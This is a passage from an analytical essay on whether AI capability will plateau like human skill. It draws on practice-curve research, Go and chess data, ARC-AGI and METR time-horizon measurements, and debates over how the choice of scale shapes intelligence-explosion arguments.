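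Go is a difficult case for Baird's argument. If a program can learn to play well from games against itself, a machine can find something new, at least in fields where ideas are easy to test. The remaining disagreement is over how many fields are like this.

### How practice levels off

Both versions of the objection rest on the claim that human ability levels off. Psychologists have measured this most often by timing people as they repeat a task. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a general rule, the power law of practice, which in its simplest form is

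T = B × N^(−α)

Here T is the time a person takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time taken on the first, and α measures how fast they learn. Each time N doubles, T falls by the same percentage, which is 29 per cent when α = 0.5.

A teaching handout by the physicist Diola Bagayoko, Bagayoko (2010), reprints the times for one problem-solving task over 20 attempts and credits them to Newell and Rosenbloom. The times at each doubling of practice are in the table. (They fall so smoothly that they are probably points on a fitted curve and not one person's raw results.)

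| Attempt | Time | Time saved since the previous row | Saved per extra attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | – | – |
| 2 | 397 | 594 | 594 |
| 4 | 241 | 156 | 78 |
| 8 | 159 | 82 | 21 |
| 16 | 109 | 50 | 6 |

Each doubling of practice takes twice as many attempts as the one before and saves less time. The eight attempts from the ninth to the sixteenth together saved the learner less than a tenth of the time that the second attempt alone had saved.

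Some of the flattening comes from measuring time per task, so these figures support the objection less strongly than they appear to. A time can't fall below zero, so the curve has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the person's skill. In terms of speed, the same learner is 2.5 times as fast on the second attempt as on the first, 4.1 times as fast on the fourth, 6.2 on the eighth and 9.1 on the sixteenth. Under the power law, speed has no upper limit, though the gains take longer and longer to arrive and a human life is short. With α = 0.5, speed doubles whenever practice quadruples.

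An exponential practice curve limits each person to a best possible time, and the gap between their current time and that best time shrinks by the same percentage with every attempt. Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued in 2000 that individuals follow this curve, and that the power law appeared because earlier researchers had averaged many people's results. Evans, Brown and colleagues accept that explanation in *Refining the Law of Practice*.

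Averaging across learners could make learning appear to slow gradually, as it would under a power law, even if each person closes a constant share of the remaining gap with every attempt. Suppose one learner closes 50 per cent of the gap each time and another closes about 7 per cent, which means the slower learner needs ten attempts to halve it. If they start with equal gaps, their average gap shrinks by 28 per cent on the first attempt. Ten attempts later, the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, and the average shrinks by only about 7 per cent each time.

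Power and exponential curves both assume that improvement is fastest at the start, but Evans and his co-authors also found that sometimes it clearly isn't. They compared the candidate laws over a broad range of tasks, using statistical methods that limit the distortion from averaging. For most types of task, *Refining the Law of Practice* favours a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near their best time.

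So the evidence supports the first step of the analogy for one person repeating one task. The best-fitting curve even resembles the S-curve people predict for technology. But its horizontal axis counts attempts, and response times on laboratory tasks are fairly different from the complex work the analogy is about.

### When a plateau breaks

*Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* points out that the laws of practice assume practice alone will take someone to their limit. This may be true of simple tasks that people can do in only a few ways, but it fails for complex tasks such as video games, where players can try many different approaches as well as practise.

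Destefano and Gray observed this in Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists have used for decades (*Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, 2016). Nine students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute each played 248 five-minute games. Their average score rose along a smooth textbook curve, but each student's own scores went flat, dipped and then jumped.

In the game, a player flies a ship around a fortress. Ten well-spaced hits make the fortress vulnerable, and a quick double shot then destroys it. Mines also appear and chase the ship, and the player can't damage the fortress until the current mine is gone. A new mine arrives five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or the previous mine, so a skilled player can stop mines from appearing by destroying the fortress every few seconds. But mines are worth points too, and one student who tried this in game 74 lost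 about 2,000 points, roughly a fifth of the usual score, and dropped the idea at once.

The same student's scores were flat from hour 15 to hour 18. They fell in hour 19, when the student flew worse and missed more shots, then rose sharply in hour 20. By then the student was often making the fortress vulnerable, holding fire until a mine appeared, and destroying both within a second of each other. This needed a new flight path, and Destefano and Gray infer that the student spent hour 19 learning it. Their evidence is that the student destroyed as many mines and fortresses in that hour as before, which would be surprising if the student had merely been tired.

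Another student found a refinement after 25 hours. Shooting a friendly mine counts as a hit on the fortress, and 70 per cent of mines are friendly, so it is better to stop at nine hits and get the tenth by shooting a friendly mine. The game's designers had not foreseen these strategies.

Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, found the same sequence when they reanalysed two classic studies of individual performance. They treat a dip as a sign that someone may be trying a new method, and a leap as a sign that it has worked. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* distinguishes an asymptote, a limit that further practice can't pass, from a plateau, a flat stretch that may end when the person finds a better method. Human Go players got past a plateau this way after the program AlphaGo beat their champions. Psychologists have long known that experts can settle on a plateau well below what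 they are capable of. Nobody can tell from a flat stretch alone whether it is a plateau or an asymptote.

This weakens the analogy, because "levels off" in its first step could mean reaching either an asymptote or a plateau. If people reach asymptotes, technology might as well. If they reach plateaus, the analogy suggests that technology will periodically stall and then jump, which is close to Kurzweil's account of one computing method replacing another.

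But the leaps could stop or get smaller. The trick with the ninth hit saved about three points per mine in a game where the first student scored around 10,000. Nine students are also a small group, and the researchers chose the cases they examined in detail because something interesting had happened in them. The study shows that a smooth average can hide discoveries, but it can't show how often discoveries occur or whether they run out.

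### Four variables at once

Practice changes what a person can do, but their underlying capacity may be fixed. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how much people can consider at once. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented results, and participants had to complete a sentence so that it described the chart correctly. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this kind of data.

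In an easy problem, two variables interact. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. With a third variable, such as icing, the difference between carrot and chocolate depends on whether the cakes are iced. Each further variable adds another dependence, and the participant has to consider all of them together. To make sure that harder problems did not simply involve more reading, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars.

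Participants were clearly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way problems. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment, quotes one participant as saying "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that four variables is about the limit. *The Magical Mystery Four* reports a similar limit from memory research, which found that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in a central memory store.

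Performance here collapses over one or two steps in difficulty, even among experienced people, rather than tapering off gently as practice curves do. If people had to solve technological problems with every variable in mind at once, the dependence version would be very strong, and technology would have stopped advancing long ago.

The experimenters had to choose unfamiliar problems because people normally break a large problem into chunks and treat each chunk as one item. A baker, for example, thinks of "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. The limit applies to the number of items, however much each contains.

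Training can extend this a great deal. In one study, two young adults with otherwise normal memories practised repeating lists of digits. After 264 sessions one could repeat 82 digits, and after 286 sessions the other could repeat 68. The best earlier results with rapidly presented digits were around 20. Chase and Ericsson explain such feats with a theory in which working memory grows with skill, and they also apply it to an expert in mental calculation and a waiter who remembered orders without writing them down. In the theory, experts attach new information to knowledge already in long-term memory and can then retrieve it almost at once. The limit of about four may well be real and permanent, but we can infer little from it about how much a trained person can get done.

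### Athletic records

Sport has some of the best long records of human performance over calendar time, the axis on which Moore's law is drawn. Athletes have competed internationally since the first modern Olympic Games in 1896, and professional trainers have spent decades refining athletes' training. Some researchers who study the results now argue that human physical performance can't improve indefinitely and has already stopped improving.

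The first official world record in the men's 100 metres, set in 1912, was 10.6 seconds, and Usain Bolt ran 9.58 in 2009. Speed increased by about 11 per cent in those 97 years. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows by that much in less than four months.

This evidence that some human abilities have a ceiling over calendar time is hard to dispute, but it is much less useful as a guide to technology. The rules of athletics keep the method nearly fixed (a sprinter may not ride a bicycle, for example) and allow only limited improvements in equipment, so the result depends on the athlete's body. Technology consists of the changes that those rules exclude, and progress in computing would probably flatten too if new tools were banned.

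### Why groups keep improving

The average microprocessor had about 25 million times as many transistors in 2021 as in 1971, though engineers presumably had the same working memory. A fixed limit on individuals therefore does not put a similar limit on technology.

It happened partly because chip designers, like the baker, work with ready-made parts. Someone designs and tests a small circuit that adds two numbers. Other engineers then combine it with other circuits into a larger part, without thinking about the transistors inside. Software places most of the parts. No one on the team understands the whole chip in detail, or needs to.

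Writing has a similar effect. The press account of the four-variable experiment starts with television cookery programmes, which put recipes online because viewers can't follow and remember everything they see. With the recipe on the counter, a cook needs to remember only the current step. A scientific paper lets a reader begin where somebody else finished, perhaps a century earlier. A person's skill is lost when they die, and each newcomer has to start at the bottom of the practice curve, but a written method stays available. A society can therefore keep improving through writing even though every individual in it levels off.

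Baird cites the thousands of scientists involved in discovering the Higgs boson as a sign that individuals are reaching their limits. He is right that none of them could have done it alone, but they succeeded by working together.

Adding people to a group also creates difficulties. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form 499,500, so a team that grows a hundredfold has about eleven thousand times as many pairs. Dividing a project into parts makes most of those conversations unnecessary, but somebody has to decide how to divide it. New members also need longer to learn what others already know, which was Baird's point about physicists with doctorates.

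The dependence version can therefore still be defended as a claim about the effort that advances require. Technology will slow if advances get harder faster than people can add researchers, tools and better ways to divide the work. Experiments on practice, memory or running measure neither of these rates.

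## The case that human limits do not bound machines

The analogy between human learners and technology fails if machines don't share the causes that make human learning level off. Many of those causes are biological. Birth limits the size of the brain, neurons are slow, and working memory holds about four items. A career lasts perhaps fifty years, and people can't copy their skills into a successor's brain.

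Machines have limits too, but engineers can loosen many of them by spending money. They can add memory or processors, and they can copy a trained program onto a thousand computers. Machines are also less constrained by time. A Go professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played millions of games against a copy of itself, according to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026).

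Baird's claim that a clever program only reflects a clever designer is especially hard to defend in the case of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo whose programmers gave it only the rules of the game. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the world's top player. Its programmers knew how to build a program that learns, but they could not have told it which moves to play.

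These arguments remove the reason for expecting a machine's ceiling to be at the human level, but they give no estimate of where that ceiling is.

### How wide is the human range?

A machine might take a week or half a century to go from matching poor human performers to surpassing the best, depending on how far apart they are. Yudkowsky's account, in which machines cross this range suddenly, assumes that it is very narrow. He treats the gap between an average person and Einstein as trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee.

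In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex explains why he came to doubt this. Go had seemed to confirm it. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI, had collected longer records showing that computers took decades to go from mediocre to outstanding in many fields.

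Grace explains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) why people with similar brains could still differ widely in intelligence. The analogy is a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl because of broken parts, such as a leaking fuel tank. A mechanic could fix a slow car in an afternoon. Someone building a first car from scratch can't expect to get from a crawl to rocket speed as quickly, because the broken car already contains nearly all the design work. If people differ in intelligence mostly because they carry different harmful mutations, the gap between a slow person and a brilliant one is similarly weak evidence of how hard it is to engineer the difference.

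This seems right but incomplete. Alexander objects that it doesn't account for the mouse, since the gap in intelligence between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

He also considers whether the brain is poorly suited to chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator manages only a few operations per second, no matter how fast the computer is. Human brains may do chess and arithmetic in a similarly roundabout way, with a few people finding a more direct one. The range of human ability would then be wide in chess and narrow in tasks that brains evolved to do. Driving relies on seeing and moving, so its range should have been narrow, but self-driving cars at the time had spent years between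 the worst human drivers and the best.

A machine's overall score may be an average of uneven abilities. A self-driving car reacts faster than any person but copes worse with icy roads, so its average performance looks human. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that AI will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that no single scale can capture. Alexander accepts that machines are uneven but is surprised that their average falls within the human range so often.

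One of his readers gave the good answer that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance, so nobody runs a tournament in compiling spreadsheets. Similarly, the first electronic computers could calculate far faster than anybody alive, but hardly anyone counts that as a crossing of the human range. A list of famous contests will therefore contain too many cases where computers crossed that range slowly.

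Alexander's last suggestion is that the human range really is enormous. Suppose that on some scale a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 at the same pace to reach Einstein's, and would spend most of that time within the human range. His evidence is brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, against 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He says the gap within the sample is about the same as the gap between its smallest brain and a chimpanzee's. The first gap is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is at least 550, so his claim needs some allowance for the chimpanzee's smaller body. He himself considers the comparison very weak evidence.

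People differ much more in performance than in brain size. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* describes such gaps as puzzling, because the known relation between an AI model's size and its performance would predict much smaller gaps between people. But productivity also depends on training and motivation, so these comparisons can't isolate what the brain contributes.

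A wide range of human ability would make a sudden leap past humanity less likely, at least while machines improve steadily, but it would not stop them from surpassing the top of that range.

### How long machines took to pass people

AI Impacts identified when machines reached beginner level at several tasks and when they later matched the best people. The studies are from 2020, so the last column shows progress only up to that year.

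| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years between | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | 13 years, until perfect play |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | at least 14 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | at least 3 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | at least 2 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | at least 5 years, but slower |

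AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the year in which a program's rating passed the highest that any human has held. It doesn't use the earlier date of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because the winner of a short match isn't necessarily the stronger player overall. On the ratings it gives, programs gained about 43 points a year before reaching the human record and about 47 a year from then until 2020. The rating for 1957 has no clear source, but there is no sign in these figures that progress slowed as programs passed the best human players.

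Some of the other dates are less certain. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* therefore says only that Chinook was close to the best player's level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because Go programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

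StarCraft is a video game of war and resource management. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) puts the finishing point at a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a strong professional who was not the world champion. Korzekwa adds that the comparison depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than human hands can. A program that wins through speed has still exceeded a human limit, though a less interesting one than a limit on strategy.

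Image recognition stands out because machines crossed the range of human performance in only three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used a test that allows five guesses at what each photograph shows. The beginner scores came from the researchers and some friends, five people in all, who got between 11 and 26 per cent of the photographs wrong. The expert score came from a person who had practised on several hundred pictures and then got 5.1 per cent wrong. One program got 15.3 per cent wrong in 2012, and another got 4.5 per cent wrong in 2015. The human range may be wider than these scores suggest, because they come from only six people and few people have ever tried to become great at ImageNet.

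Four of the five tasks are games, and AI Impacts warns that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. Still, machines kept improving after they passed the human standard in all five. This gives little support to the idea that difficulty rises sharply at the level the best people reach.

### Tests from 2026

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to avoid the bias towards games that experts have studied for centuries, and their puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60 per cent, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The human average is a lower bar than the best human scores, which AI Impacts used for chess.

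People are still ahead on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games that come without instructions. Humans can solve every game, while the best AI system scored about half of one per cent when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software the foundation uses to connect models to the games when it compares different companies' models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with other software, which includes OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

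The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models, and it shows a clear gap between Astra and people. The higher one suggests that much of the gap came from how the model handled its record of the game, which is roughly a limit on working memory. OpenAI's engineers could change that limit with software, but nobody can do the same for a person who loses track of a fifth variable.

### Sixty-six years of level play

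In Go, machines have also provided a test of whether a plateau in human play was the limit of what humans could achieve. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

For each move a player made, the researchers had KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, choose a move in the same position. KataGo then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The researchers subtracted the difference, in percentage points, from 100 to score the player's decision. If KataGo's move gave a 52 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gave 49, the decision scored 97.

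From 1950 to 2016 the average barely changed. It began to rise after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared, and it was clearly higher by the end of the data. The method corrects for differences between players, so it mostly compares each player with the same player in other years. The flat stretch could therefore hide a slow improvement from one generation to the next, but such an improvement could not easily explain the sudden rise at the end.

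Professionals also became more adventurous. The researchers looked in each game for the first move that produced a sequence not found in earlier records. Over the decades this move tended to come later and later because the records were filling up, but after the superhuman programs arrived it suddenly came earlier. Before then, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, so the gap shrank to less than 0.1.

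The professionals could have done all this by memorising the computer's moves, so Shin and his co-authors tested that explanation. They found that the roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games had departed from every recorded sequence, and players could hardly have memorised answers to new positions. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the computer's recommended line. Finally, the rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the historical record, dated to just before the superhuman programs appeared, so that copying one would no longer count as novel.

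These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. They can't establish that novelty caused the improvement, which Shin and colleagues leave open.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers gives better evidence that the programs were responsible. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) followed 357 Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Their play hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see the program's moves but not the reasons for them. It improved markedly after October 2017, when free programs came out that showed the estimated chance of winning after any move and how the game might continue. Professionals who couldn't use these programs because they were away on military service did not improve.

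So the flat stretch was what psychologists who study practice curves would call a plateau rather than an asymptote. Players could learn more once they had a better teacher. Ke Jie, the world's top player, drew a harsher conclusion after losing to AlphaGo in 2017, saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

His remark also bears on an objection in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), which argues that human intelligence is collective, so a machine that outperforms individuals has not surpassed it. The objection is fair for most tests, including ARC-AGI. But Go professionals study one another's games, review their own with opponents, and inherit centuries of theory, so by beating them AlphaGo also beat much of what the whole community had worked out.

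### The limits that players still have

The same studies contain evidence of human limits. In the Korean data, the improvement came almost entirely in the first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140, where groups of stones collide and professionals lose the most ground to the computer, were no better in 2020 than before AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues speculate that the middle of the game may be too complex, and vary too much between matches, for people to draw general lessons from it.

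*Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that players' decisions improved by about two percentage points in less than two years after a free program appeared, and then stopped improving. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a similar pattern in style. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. A high score means a single move can affect several fights at once. Scores in professional games were steady from 1980 to 2007. They began to rise after 2008, when programs were improving but still weaker than professionals, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled somewhat lower, though still above their original level. Players now take on more complicated positions, but their errors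 still accumulate through the late middle game, while the programs' errors stay rare.

Beginners create even more of this complexity than masters do, so a more complicated game is not necessarily a better one. The early start also means that AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games dating back to 1600 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. Together, the studies suggest that learning from superhuman programs raised the human plateau by a limited amount, after which people levelled off again, far below the programs.

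### What people fail to find but can learn

Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment that included a comparison without machines, which the history of Go lacks. Participants chose ten steps through a network of linked nodes, trying to score as many points as possible. Each step changed their score, by anything from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 400. The best route began with several losses, because only those steps led to the links worth 400. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this route.

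Thirty groups took part, each with five generations of eight players. Players in later generations watched and copied someone from the generation before, usually the highest scorer. Half the groups contained only people. In the other half, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of a learning program, and nobody was told which players were machines.

In the all-human groups, one person in 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The program found it in less than five minutes, practising on 1,000 networks while a human practised on six. In all 15 mixed groups, at least one person learned the strategy from a machine, and in nine, people were still passing it on in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. About 30 to 50 per cent of the later players in the mixed groups could describe the strategy in words.

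The researchers built the task around a known human weakness, so it can't show how often such blind spots occur in real problems. But it does show that a whole population can be unable to discover a strategy that each member could easily learn. Human performance may therefore level off because of what people think to try, rather than what they are able to do.

### Where a machine could stall

A machine that outperforms people has passed the human plateau, but it may still reach one of its own. Draughts is the clearest case. In 2007 researchers worked out perfect play from the starting position and showed that it guarantees each side at least a draw. The game itself therefore limits every player, human or machine, to a draw at best against a perfect opponent.

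The way a machine learns could impose a different ceiling. The programs that far surpassed people all had some way of detecting human mistakes. The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned from human games, but it also played against itself, and the rules of Go determined who won. If its makers had trained it only to predict professional moves and had asked professionals to grade its answers, the professionals would have marked better moves as mistakes, and the program would probably have learned the habits that kept human play level for 66 years.

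A machine that learns from people can perform better than any one of them. If three annotators each label a picture correctly nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 97 times out of 100. A machine that learns from the majority can therefore be more accurate than any of the three. Voting corrects only errors that differ from person to person. When everybody makes the same mistake, adding more people makes the wrong answer look more certain.

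*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI will level off near the limit of human knowledge, and that prediction is most plausible here. Brinkmann and colleagues think that most AI systems now used in education and research stay within what people have already discovered, and they describe games as a rare case in which machines have taught people new ways of solving problems. One exception to the first claim is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than any expert can. Its training data included shapes measured in laboratories, so it could be corrected by something other than human opinion. However, biologists have not yet developed new intuitions from its success.

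Whether human limits apply to machines depends on the field. A program that writes essays or gives political advice may have only human approval to learn from, and it could stop improving once its judges can no longer tell better work from worse. In computer hardware, engineers can measure whether a new chip runs faster than the old one without relying on human judgement, but they have to build the chip first.

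## How the choice of measure makes a curve flat or vertical

Intelligence, unlike the speed of a chip, has no agreed unit, so anyone who plots its growth has to choose one. The same progress can appear as a straight line, an exponential or a curve that becomes vertical on a particular date, depending on the unit.

### Chess on two scales

Ed Felten used chess to argue that fast growth in computing need not bring fast growth in intelligence. In his second post for CITP, from January 2018, he wrote that computing power grew by 60 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months, and that the algorithms in chess programs had also improved exponentially. Yet the programs' Elo ratings, which he plotted from the 1980s onwards, rose in a nearly straight line.

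The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. This is true whether the ratings are 1,600 and 1,500 or 3,400 and 3,300.

Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. Let I be a machine's intelligence, and suppose its performance as a designer rises only with the logarithm of I. Leaving out constants,

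dI/dt = log I

and after a long time T, I is roughly T log T. That is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 10 and T = 100, T log T grows 20-fold and a straight line grows tenfold, so there would be no intelligence explosion. Felten did not claim to know that design works this way. He found it very plausible, having studied computational complexity, and thought the possibility was enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

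Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is an exponential in strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and strength here means the underlying measure, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. A gap of 100 points is a strength ratio of about 1.78, and a gap of 400 points is a ratio of ten. Programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so their strength doubled roughly every 2.4 years.

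In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepted that the two scales make identical predictions. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Those are good reasons to use Elo for ranking people, but they don't show whether a machine's research speed would follow its Elo points or its strength. The T log T result assumes that it follows something like Elo points.

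The calculation can be redone with strength. If strength doubles every 2.4 years while computing power doubles every 1.5, strength grows roughly as computing power raised to 0.6. (Better algorithms also contributed, so the true exponent is probably lower.) The equation becomes dI/dt = I^0.6, and I grows roughly like T^2.5, which is much faster than T log T but slower than any exponential. So Felten's conclusion that chess-like returns would not produce an explosion still holds on this scale, but growth is no longer close to a straight line.

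### Perfect play and falling error rates

Felten then argued that chess ratings would soon level off on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes a wrong move once every two games, so that half of the games contain no mistake. Against a perfect opponent, this player would score half the points in the flawless games and at worst lose all the others. The player would therefore score at least 25 per cent overall, so the perfect opponent's rating can be at most about 200 points higher.

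The computer scientist Ken Regan estimated that perfect chess play would have a rating of around 3,600. Felten put the best program on his graph, Stockfish, at about 3,400 in 2018, and DeepMind's new program AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. At 50 points a year, ratings could grow for only a couple more years. One reader, an international master in correspondence chess, thought AlphaZero's new style of play was evidence that programs were not yet so close to perfect. The exact limit was uncertain, but chess must have one, as draughts does, and a machine could reach it while still improving at other things.

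For tasks such as recognising faces, Felten thought the error rate was a clear natural measure. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* uses it in a simple model of what AI is worth. The human error rate stays constant, while the AI's falls exponentially. People use the AI's decisions only once they are more accurate than their own, so the value of the decisions stays flat until then, rises sharply, and levels off as errors become too rare to matter.

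The table gives an invented case in which people make errors 5 per cent of the time and the AI's error rate halves every year.

| Year | AI error rate | Right answers from the better of the two | AI answers per error | Steps in a row the AI gets right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 40 | 27 |
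| 4 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 80 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.63% | 99.4% | 160 | 111 |

The third column is Felten's curve, in which half of all the benefit that AI can ever bring arrives in the first year after it matches human performance. The values in the fourth column describe the same machine and double every year.

Felten acknowledged that reality would probably be somewhat better than his model, since improvement at one task can make other tasks easier. The last column shows one way this can happen. If a job needs many right answers in a row and one mistake ruins it, each halving of the error rate doubles the length of job the machine can manage. An improvement from 98.75 to 99.4 per cent, which matters little for labelling one photograph, therefore matters a great deal for writing a long computer program that works.

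A reader of the post also asked whether a sudden, permanent step up is a kind of singularity. A step in chess alone clearly isn't. If similar steps came in most kinds of work within a few years, many people would call that a singularity, even though every curve had levelled off.

### Which infinities survive a change of scale

The argument over Elo and strength can't be settled, because exponentiating any steadily rising measure makes it exponential, and taking the logarithm of any exponential makes it a straight line. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that taking logarithms never creates or removes a singularity.

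As the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/4) passes through 2, 4 and 8, its base-2 logarithm passes through 1, 2 and 3. Both become infinite after four years, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. The logarithm of the exponential 2^(t/2) is t/2, and neither has a singularity. Whether chess is improving exponentially therefore depends on the scale, but both scales give the same answer about whether it is heading for infinity on a particular date.

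A change of measure can remove a singularity when it converts an unbounded scale into a bounded one. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. Suppose a system's success rate rises by one percentage point a year, from 96 per cent to 100. The number of tasks it completes per failure goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. Plotted over time, this number rises to a vertical asymptote, while the success rate follows a straight line to 100 per cent.

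When an infinity comes from the way physicists describe something, they call it a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole has an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that other coordinates remove it. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

So a measure of AI could reach infinity without anything impossible happening, and the event might matter less than the graph suggests. Ord gives the example of an AI with unlimited computing power, which would solve many problems but might still be poor at work whose quality no program can check. A broader measure of intelligence would then stay finite even though efficiency had become infinite.

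### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress could behave this way. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks range from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

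To find a time horizon, METR first pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt every task six times. Finally it fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, t:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

The 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β), the task length at which success and failure are equally likely and the log-odds are therefore zero. α measures how well the AI does on very short tasks, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

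In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. METR (2026) gives these values, in minutes:

| AI system | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The estimated doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For systems since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those since 2024 from 109 to 89. The systems had not changed, and most of the difference came from the tasks, so some of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR includes.

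METR published these values before it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The graph has therefore reached the end of its usable range and can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

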